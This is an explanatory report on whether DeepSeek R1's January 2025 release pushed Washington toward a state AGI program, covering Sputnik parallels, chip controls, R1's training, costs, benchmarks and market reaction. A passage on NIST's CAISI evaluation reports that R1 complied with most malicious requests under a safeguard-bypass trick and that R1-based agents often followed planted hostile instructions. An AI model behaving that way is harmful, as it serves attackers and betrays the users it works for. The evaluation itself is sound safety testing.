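# Washington's reaction to DeepSeek R1: did a rival's breakthrough trigger a state AGI program?

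## The claim that a rival's breakthrough would start a state AGI program

In January 2025 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems, and US technology stocks fell sharply within days. Many commentators compared the release to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 and that shocked the United States into action on rockets, science and schooling. The comparison implied that once a rival visibly caught up in AI, Washington would start a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project would be on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in the Second World War, or Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon.

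The rival-breakthrough trigger is the hypothesis that a visible AI advance by a foreign rival would cause a government to start a state AGI program. The prediction and the program both need precise definitions before R1 can count as evidence. Otherwise, almost any federal spending on AI after January 2025 could pass for the program, and almost any earlier warning about China could pass for the prediction.

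### AGI and the four tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI as a system "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the smartest humans at every task. The second half of that definition is far more demanding, since a system that only matched an ordinary accountant at accounting could meet the first half but not the second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, separates the two ideas in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In his account, AGI comes first, and "superintelligence", AI much smarter than humans, follows shortly after.

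A state AGI program is a federal effort that funds, directs and concentrates work whose stated goal is AGI. An effort has to pass four tests to count as one:

1. Money. The government spends on the scale of a megaproject, or uses legal compulsion to redirect private resources on that scale.
2. Direction. Federal officials decide what gets built, in what order and by whom.
3. Goal. The effort openly aims at general AI at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models that exist at the time.
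4. Concentration. One organization, or one chain of command over several, runs the work.

Spending on past programs gives a benchmark for a state AGI program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) puts both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about half a percent of GDP in their peak funding years. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), which called for an Apollo-style program three months after R1, gives a figure of about 0.4 percent a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's economy. The government can also use compulsion in place of some of that spending. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and a "DX" rating gives an order the highest priority. A DX rating on AI chips would let a federal project take them ahead of every commercial customer.

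A program can pass the direction test without public ownership. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which private firms do the work and the government decides what that work is. A program can also be concentrated and still contain several efforts. The Manhattan Project pursued rival methods of producing bomb fuel at the same time, under one general. Barnett and Scher consider nationalizing the AI companies, championing one developer, building a separate government project, or forming a public-private partnership, and they leave open whether a project should contain one effort or several. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes the strictest version, in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control.

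The four tests are meant mainly to exclude near misses, and there were already many. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put a great deal of federal money into American chip factories, but it set no AGI goal and did not put the government in charge of AI research. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced AI Next, a multi-year, $2 billion campaign that passes the test for direction, but its entire budget is a fiftieth of one year of Apollo spending at today's scale. Barnett and Scher treat help with company security, funding for computing infrastructure and limits on chip exports as an early, softer kind of involvement, some of it already under way when they wrote.

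In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote in a memo to the president that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI program. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for one.

### Five links between a surprise and a program

A foreign model cannot start an American program by itself. Several things have to happen first, and each can fail. The rival has to produce a signal that outsiders can see. People in Washington have to see it as a threat rather than as a curiosity or good news for American buyers. Someone with influence has to demand action. Finally, the government has to choose a state AGI program that passes the four tests, even though it always has cheaper options than a megaproject.

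Someone can find every step in a prediction plausible and still be wrong to expect the result, because the steps' probabilities multiply. For illustration, if a prediction requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five happen is about 17%.

The most doubtful part of the claim is the assumption that Washington would respond by building AGI itself. Alarm about China is much better evidence that Washington will do something dramatic than that it will choose this particular response.

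### What people said would start one

Aschenbrenner made the fullest forecast from before R1. He predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project," and insisted that this was a forecast, not a wish. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates the manuscript's release to 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected a slow build-up and then a sudden response, as in the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then, within a few more weeks, shut down the country while Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

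He named three developments that would push Washington toward a state AGI program. Leading scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close. AI systems would give the first frightening demonstrations of their abilities, perhaps by helping novices make biological weapons or by hacking critical systems on their own. And the government would discover that Chinese spies had penetrated the American AI companies, which he thought "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". He expected that by around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn somber and officials would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

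That list does not include a Chinese company releasing a strong model. China matters a great deal in the chapter, as the thief of American secrets and the probable sponsor of "a formidable AGI effort", but no rival's product launch prompts Washington to act. Aschenbrenner also expected openly released models to trail the leaders by a couple of years, which would have made a surprise like R1 unlikely.

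His atomic precedent doesn't fit the claimed trigger any better. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Barnett and Scher point out that American leaders' fear that Nazi Germany would get a bomb first partly drove the project. But Germany had not built one. If the Manhattan Project is the model, experts' belief that a weapon was possible mattered more than any public display by the enemy.

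Kannegieter objected to an earlier step in the argument, saying that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. This matters for the program too, because a government that waits for expert consensus won't start one while experts disagree.

The second argument came from an official advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024 and approved by all 12 members, makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The first of the ten is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

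The commission attached no condition to its recommendation. It wanted Congress to act at once, even though it found that the United States "currently leads the world in developing robust AI models". It reasoned that in a long competition, whoever gets ahead in certain technologies may tip the balance of power. The recommendation is therefore no evidence that the commission expected a Chinese breakthrough to start a program. But the proposal existed two months before R1, which makes the hypothesis easier to test. If Congress lacked only a surprise, R1 should have prompted it to act.

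However, Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategies for its proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day of publication, The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's newsletter on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for such a race "threadbare". The commission's own chapter partly supports that criticism, because its account of Chinese policy focuses on chips, subsidies and an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into the ordinary economy, none of which is a race to build AGI.

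A January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as national programs that openly aim to reach AGI. The memo does not mention R1, but it says DeepSeek's earlier V3 model reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and a recent version of Meta's Llama. V3 is one item in a long comparison that also covers patents, electricity output, 5G base stations and private investment (in 2023 American firms drew almost nine times as much as Chinese ones). The think tank thought the United States still led in model performance "for now" and that China was better organized. It argued for action on the grounds that a new president was taking office and AGI was near.

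What the three had in mind differs as much as their reasons:

| Test | Situational Awareness | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Special Competitive Studies Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or compulsion | Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Multiyear contracts and a DX rating for AI supplies; no sum | New funding vehicles for a series of programs; no sum, but an "affordable cost" |
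| Direction | Government at the helm, perhaps through a joint venture with AI and cloud companies | Executive branch contracts with companies; who steers the research stays open | The president's "AI czar" oversees a computing cluster, and a general officer leads it |
| Goal | Superintelligence, by way of AGI | AGI | AGI platforms and applications for national security |
| Concentration | Leading labs merge "voluntarily"; a few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Unspecified | Several parallel "moonshots", plus a steering committee that reports to the president |

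Aschenbrenner's Project would pass all four tests. The commission's would pass the test on goal, and might pass the one on money if Congress funded it generously. The think tank's plan is the hardest to judge, because it called for many moonshots at once and listed nationalization as an issue still to clarify. Its steering committee, modelled on the 1940 National Defense Research Committee that drove work on radar and the atomic bomb, would provide some of the concentration the plan otherwise lacks.

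None of the three claimed that a rival's model release would start a state program. The trigger hypothesis combines the urgency of the race with China, the Manhattan Project as the model for the response, and Sputnik as the model for the cause.

### What Sputnik set off, and when

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. According to *Sputnik, 1957*, a short history by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the satellite weighed 184 pounds, much more than anything the Americans were then developing, and the Soviets soon launched two more, one carrying a dog.

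Sputnik itself was harmless, but the rocket that launched it frightened people. An object in low orbit travels at a little under 8 kilometers a second, and a warhead needs only slightly less speed to cross from one continent to another, so a rocket that can launch a satellite is most of the way to being an intercontinental missile. The Soviets had exploded a hydrogen bomb four years earlier, so a Soviet missile might soon deliver a nuclear bomb to an American city in less than an hour. In the words of the National Park Service, this prospect revived a "Pearl Harbor atmosphere". Many Americans took Sputnik as confirmation that the Soviets had a working intercontinental missile, as NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* recounts. But an orbiting satellite does not prove that a warhead can survive re-entry or land near its target.

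The government was less surprised than the public. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, show that the Eisenhower administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957. American Heritage describes a hostile press conference on 9 October at which Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". In private he moved faster. The Eisenhower Library lists documents from a National Security Council discussion of the satellite's security implications and American missile programs on 10 October, and from a conference with the president on science education on 15 October.

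This detail complicates the five links, because the administration learned little from the signal. The Park Service says Eisenhower "reluctantly accelerated" the American missile program under public pressure. In this case, the public's demand for action had more effect than officials' own reading of the threat.

The measures then came at very different speeds:

| Date | Event | Time after Sputnik |
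|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | The American satellite Vanguard explodes on the launch pad | 2 months |
| 31 January 1958 | The first American satellite, Explorer, reaches orbit | 4 months |
| February 1958 | The Pentagon sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) | 4 months |
| July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the act that creates NASA | Almost 10 months |
| September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which funds science, mathematics and language study | 11 months |
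| April 1961 | The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin becomes the first human in space | 3 years 6 months |
| May 1961 | President Kennedy asks Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing, the goal of Apollo | 3 years 7 months |

Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created two new agencies, passed a law on schools and universities, and sped up its missile work, but it had no megaproject with a single goal. Apollo came three and a half years after Sputnik, following a second Soviet triumph and the election of Kennedy, who had campaigned on a "missile gap" in 1960 and needed to put the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961 behind him. Most of the explanation for Apollo therefore lies in events after Sputnik, and the length of the delay complicates any early verdict on R1.

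China's reaction to AlphaGo is a closer parallel in subject matter. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go, and the commission reports that Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Two months later China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030. A foreign AI success seems to have helped move the government to act quickly. But the government backed a whole sector with funding and targets, so its response fails the test of concentration and, on the commission's description, the test of goal.

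### Weights, compute and the chip controls before R1

Washington was using a tool against Chinese AI well before R1, and how it works depends on a few technical facts. A model such as R1 is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training adjusts these numbers on data until the model's outputs are good. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and most of it comes from specialized chips. Companies buy so much compute because performance improves as the model, the data and the compute grow together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

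An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, and competitors can study it and build on it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Reasoning models, such as R1, work through intermediate steps before they answer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work that produced them.

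Chips are the easiest of these ingredients to control. Software and ideas cross borders in seconds, but advanced chips are physical goods. A handful of firms design them, chiefly Nvidia and AMD in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them. The commission's chapter cites an estimate that Chinese makers of leading-edge logic chips were about five years behind in high-volume production. Export controls exploit that gap by banning the sale of listed goods to certain countries or firms, or by requiring a license for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls.

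In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of tools for making advanced chips and of chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the processing power of its best product but had slower links between chips. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping link speed from its main criterion. Huw Roberts notes in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, that the H800s DeepSeek used date from the period between the two rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less processing power, and could still sell it to China without a license in mid-January 2025.

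BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024. It restricted the fast memory that AI chips depend on and more types of chipmaking tools. It also added about 140 organizations to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods. In its final week in office, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion" framework, which extended licensing to most of the world and capped the number of chips many countries could buy. Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of it.

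The most readily available tool in January 2025 was therefore the export control regime, which had a staff, a legal basis and more than two years of use and revision behind it. Even the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project used another of its ten key recommendations to call for strengthening that regime, with more experts and agents for BIS. The government can change a chip threshold by regulation, while a state AGI program needs Congress, a budget and the cooperation or coercion of several very rich companies.

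### What would count for the trigger, and against it

The clearest support would be a federal effort that passes all four tests, that nobody had set in motion before 20 January 2025, and that its sponsors justified by pointing to a Chinese model. The commission's proposal already existed by that date, so if Congress had adopted it in the spring of 2025, it would still be unclear whether R1 had changed any votes. Smaller steps would be partial support, such as a new agency with AGI as its declared aim but a modest budget, or a DX rating for AI chips without a central project. Either would mean that a surprise can move Washington part of the way toward a state AGI program, much as Sputnik led to ARPA and NASA within a year.

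The hypothesis would be weakened most if officials saw the model, called it a threat and demanded action, but the government then chose tighter chip rules, bans on the product or help for private builders instead of a state AGI program. It would be hard to attribute that outcome to a weak signal, because officials would have been alarmed.

If Washington instead reacted little, the evidence would be weaker, and its weight would depend largely on whether R1 warranted alarm. Roberts defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and he thought DeepSeek's models fell short of that. If officials correctly judged that R1 only nearly matched American models, their response doesn't test the later steps between a rival's breakthrough and a state AGI program.

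A state program could also start for some other reason, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure or the theft of an American company's model weights. That would confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast of a program but would not support the claim that a rival's breakthrough would start one, even if every speech in favor of the program mentioned China. The absence of a program by the end of 2026 does not refute his forecast, since he expected one by 2027 or 2028.

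## What DeepSeek released and how close it came to the American frontier

The first of the five links is a signal visible to outsiders, and DeepSeek produced two within a month. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, highlights two claims that accompanied R1, that it approached the best closed Western systems and that it cost a small fraction as much to train. The first claim holds up fairly well on mathematics and competitive programming and less well elsewhere. Whether the second is true depends almost entirely on which costs one counts.

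### How V3 and R1 work

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). In this design, called a mixture of experts, large parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, the "experts". A router scores the experts for each token and, in V3, picks 8 out of 256 (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025), while some shared experts process every token. The model can therefore store as much as a very large network, while each token takes about as much computation as it would in a network one-eighteenth the size.

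A mixture-of-experts model trains badly if the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this by adding a small bias to each expert's score, which they lowered after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raised when it received too few. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual longer ones. Because DeepSeek trained on the H800, which has slow links between chips, they arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while still computing.

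R1 began with the base version of V3, before any training in how to answer questions. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward makes the successful attempts more likely. Each round went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward covered the format, so that the model kept its reasoning apart from its answer.
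3. Each answer got a score relative to its group: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the parameters made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, within limits that kept any single change small.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, for example, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong provide this signal.

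DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason during this stage. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training rounds. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check its work, often writing "wait" when it did.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again. It followed this with training on about 800,000 more examples and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

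R1's training method works best where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues concede that reliable rewards are hard to design for tasks such as writing, and that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering. R1 was strong evidence that a Chinese company could build a reasoning model, but weak evidence of progress toward AGI.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a license that allowed free copying and broad reuse. It also let users read the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own model, o1.

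### The scores beside o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 and with several ordinary chat models. The table shows some of their results, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet representing the chat models.

| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
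| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 | 717 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics. Their scores on the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, differed by 0.6 percentage points, or less than one problem. R1 was behind o1 in science and code editing and far behind in factual knowledge. Claude, which was not a reasoning model, beat them both at repairing real software.

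All of these figures are DeepSeek's own except o1's, which DeepSeek took from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The two companies may have set up the tests differently. DeepSeek removed test questions from its training data by searching for matching strings of words, but it acknowledged that this misses paraphrases, so some scores on older tests may be too high. As is common when a company announces a model, the claim of parity rested at first on DeepSeek's own account.

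### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's famous cost figure, $5.576 million, is for V3, and the company published it a month before R1. Training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, enough to finish pre-training in less than two months.

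DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment retrains the model without one component to see what that component contributed, and a lab runs many of these, along with trial runs that fail, before it settles on a final design. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips, because it assumes the chips were rented by the hour. V3 also learned from an early model in the R1 series during its final stage of training, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to have included developing that model.

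Guo and colleagues reported R1's training cost later, in the revised paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. They counted 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. That figure covers only the work of turning V3's base model into R1. Adding the $5.576 million for training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes research. Guo and colleagues also mention preparatory experiments on a smaller model with Nvidia's older A100 chips, but their cost table counts only H800 time.

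DeepSeek's reported figure for V3's final training run is probably honest. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it independently, using general formulas for training compute. These predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of V3's design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, so V3 was in line with known scaling laws. The check doesn't cover what the company spent before the final run.

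The dispute over DeepSeek's real resources concerned everything outside the V3 run. Shortly after R1's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not published an inventory to check this against. If the estimate is right, the V3 run used about 4 percent of those chips, so the figures for the run and for the company's total resources can both be true. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that his problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips. That is hard to reconcile with an abundance of chips, but he could have had tens of thousands and still wanted more. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cautions that the evidence of DeepSeek's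 low costs was mostly self-reported and that later analyses cast doubt on it.

A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates that computing cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3's final run cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much. But training gets cheaper every year for all developers, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

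Tim Fist, who works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that V3 "wasn't too far off" the industry trend (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He estimated that V3 took about a tenth of the computing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable American model about eight months older, and that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry. At that rate, however, the cost would fall only about 2.5-fold in eight months, and a tenfold fall would take about 20 months. His figures therefore put V3 roughly a year ahead of the trend in efficiency, though the estimate for Claude's computing comes from outsiders and could easily be wrong by enough to change that.

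### The price of using R1

Most customers never train a model. They pay its owner for each token, through a connection called an API, and here R1's advantage was easy to see. Taboga lists the prices at the time, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |

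R1's price was about one twenty-seventh that of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September 2024. The ratio does not show that R1 was 27 times cheaper to run, because prices include the seller's margin and OpenAI had little competition in reasoning models until R1 appeared. Because R1's weights were open, any company with suitable chips could also offer the model and compete on price. Investors who sold chip stocks a week later were reacting more to the low reported costs and low prices than to the benchmark scores.

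### Distillation and the accusation of copying

To distill a model, a developer asks it a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own work. It trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and released them alongside R1.

In late January 2025, American officials and companies accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models without permission. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said on television that there was substantial evidence of this. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some signs of distillation but gave no details. Its terms of service forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs faced the same accusation in later years.

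DeepSeek answers the accusation in an appendix to the revised R1 paper. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny intentionally including OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* credits the company with clarifying how it acquired V3's data, but notes that it did not separate the data it crawled itself from existing public datasets. The denial also doesn't address the whole accusation, because it covers only pre-training, and R1's later training reused part of V3's fine-tuning data.

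Copying can't easily account for R1's reasoning. OpenAI did not show o1's full reasoning to users, so there was little of it to copy, and R1-Zero improved during a stage that rewarded correct answers and supplied no examples. But the training started from V3, and Guo and colleagues say that V3's training text contained many worked solutions, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of those solutions may well have come from American models. The public evidence supports indirect borrowing but does not prove deliberate large-scale copying.

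The distinction affects how threatening R1 should have looked. If DeepSeek depended heavily on the outputs of American models, it could follow the leaders quickly but would have found it harder to overtake them, and the natural response was to guard those models.

### How many months behind?

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1. Anyone who compared R1 with o1 in late January 2025 could reasonably conclude that China had almost caught up.

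Fist told the subcommittee that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were "about eight months behind the state of the art". His footnote bases this estimate on V3, which scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that had reportedly finished training some eight months earlier. He drew the comparison from a public leaderboard and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in the answer. Fist did not compare R1 with o1, though people have often read his estimate as a judgment on R1.

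The two estimates measure different things. Release dates show when the public could use a model, but companies may hold back a finished model for months. Fist's method starts from the end of training, and it leaves out the kind of model in which DeepSeek had come closest. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, although customers could not yet use it. R1 therefore matched a model that was no longer the best. Reasonable estimates of the gap range from two to eight months, and in none of them is DeepSeek ahead, as Roberts required for a genuine Sputnik moment.

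Washington had not measured the capabilities of DeepSeek's models itself. Fist complained that the government's first reaction relied only on DeepSeek's own analysis, even though the company's research had been public all along. He wanted a federal team that could assess foreign models before they made the news.

### The official evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an assessment of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

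The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model also did the same work as V3.1 for 35 percent less on average, which shows that a low price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their work. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

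Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's tests don't settle how close R1 was to the American frontier in January, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 both came out later and CAISI didn't estimate the gap in months. MeriTalk reported that CAISI also warned of known methodological limitations in its measurements. The security findings are probably the most reliable, since a weakness that large is unlikely to result from the choice of benchmark.

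DeepSeek released a preview of its next-generation model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, and on 1 May CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Fitting this to 16 benchmarks and 35 models gives each model one score, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving any given task.

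V4 Pro matched models released only two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI's results largely agreed on competition mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three exams and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. V4 Pro fell further behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

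CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The figure compares only publicly released models, so it doesn't account for any that American labs kept private. The cost comparison had reversed since September, and V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

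### DeepSeek in late 2026

V4 Pro became generally available in August 2026, and in September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that is also free to download and use commercially. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests supported the claim of good performance for the price but did not show a clear lead in intelligence.

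DeepSeek's 17 October update scored 77 on a software development benchmark in the company's own tests, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73. China's state-run Global Times reported the scores in *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 5 as its top model by then. IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* reports analysts' complaint that DeepSeek had also compared V4 Pro with rivals' older models.

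The October update scored 45 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. According to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, the update was not first among large open-weight models and tended to invent answers when it lacked the facts. It remained cheap, at $0.60 per million output tokens in off-peak hours, against $25 for Opus 5. In early November, the Chinese technology news service 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that DeepSeek had begun limited testing of a stronger model, V4.1 Pro. The evidence was one developer's private set of 50 tasks, of which the new version solved 32 and its predecessor 24.

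## The market selloff and the "Sputnik moment" debate in Washington

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, when American stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday. Most of the fall in share prices came the following Monday. That evening Trump spoke to House Republicans about DeepSeek, and for the rest of the week investors, executives and think tanks argued over what R1 meant and what Washington should do. Their argument bears on the second of the five links, in which people in Washington come to see a rival's advance as a threat.

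### A week between release and selloff

Investors learned few new facts that week, but more people were paying attention. DeepSeek's $5.576 million cost figure had been public since December, and R1's paper and weights since 20 January. Taboga links the market's delayed reaction to the time adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. Over the weekend before the selloff, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Hill.

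The cost figure was more startling because, the day after R1 came out, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers. Within a few days, investors heard that AI required half a trillion dollars and that a Chinese company had managed with less than six million. In *The real DeepSeek revelation*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) blames the selloff on this coincidence and a weekend of exaggeration on social media. Some of the exaggeration was hostile to DeepSeek. On 24 January the entrepreneur Neal Khosla wrote on X that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" faking the low cost to hurt American companies.

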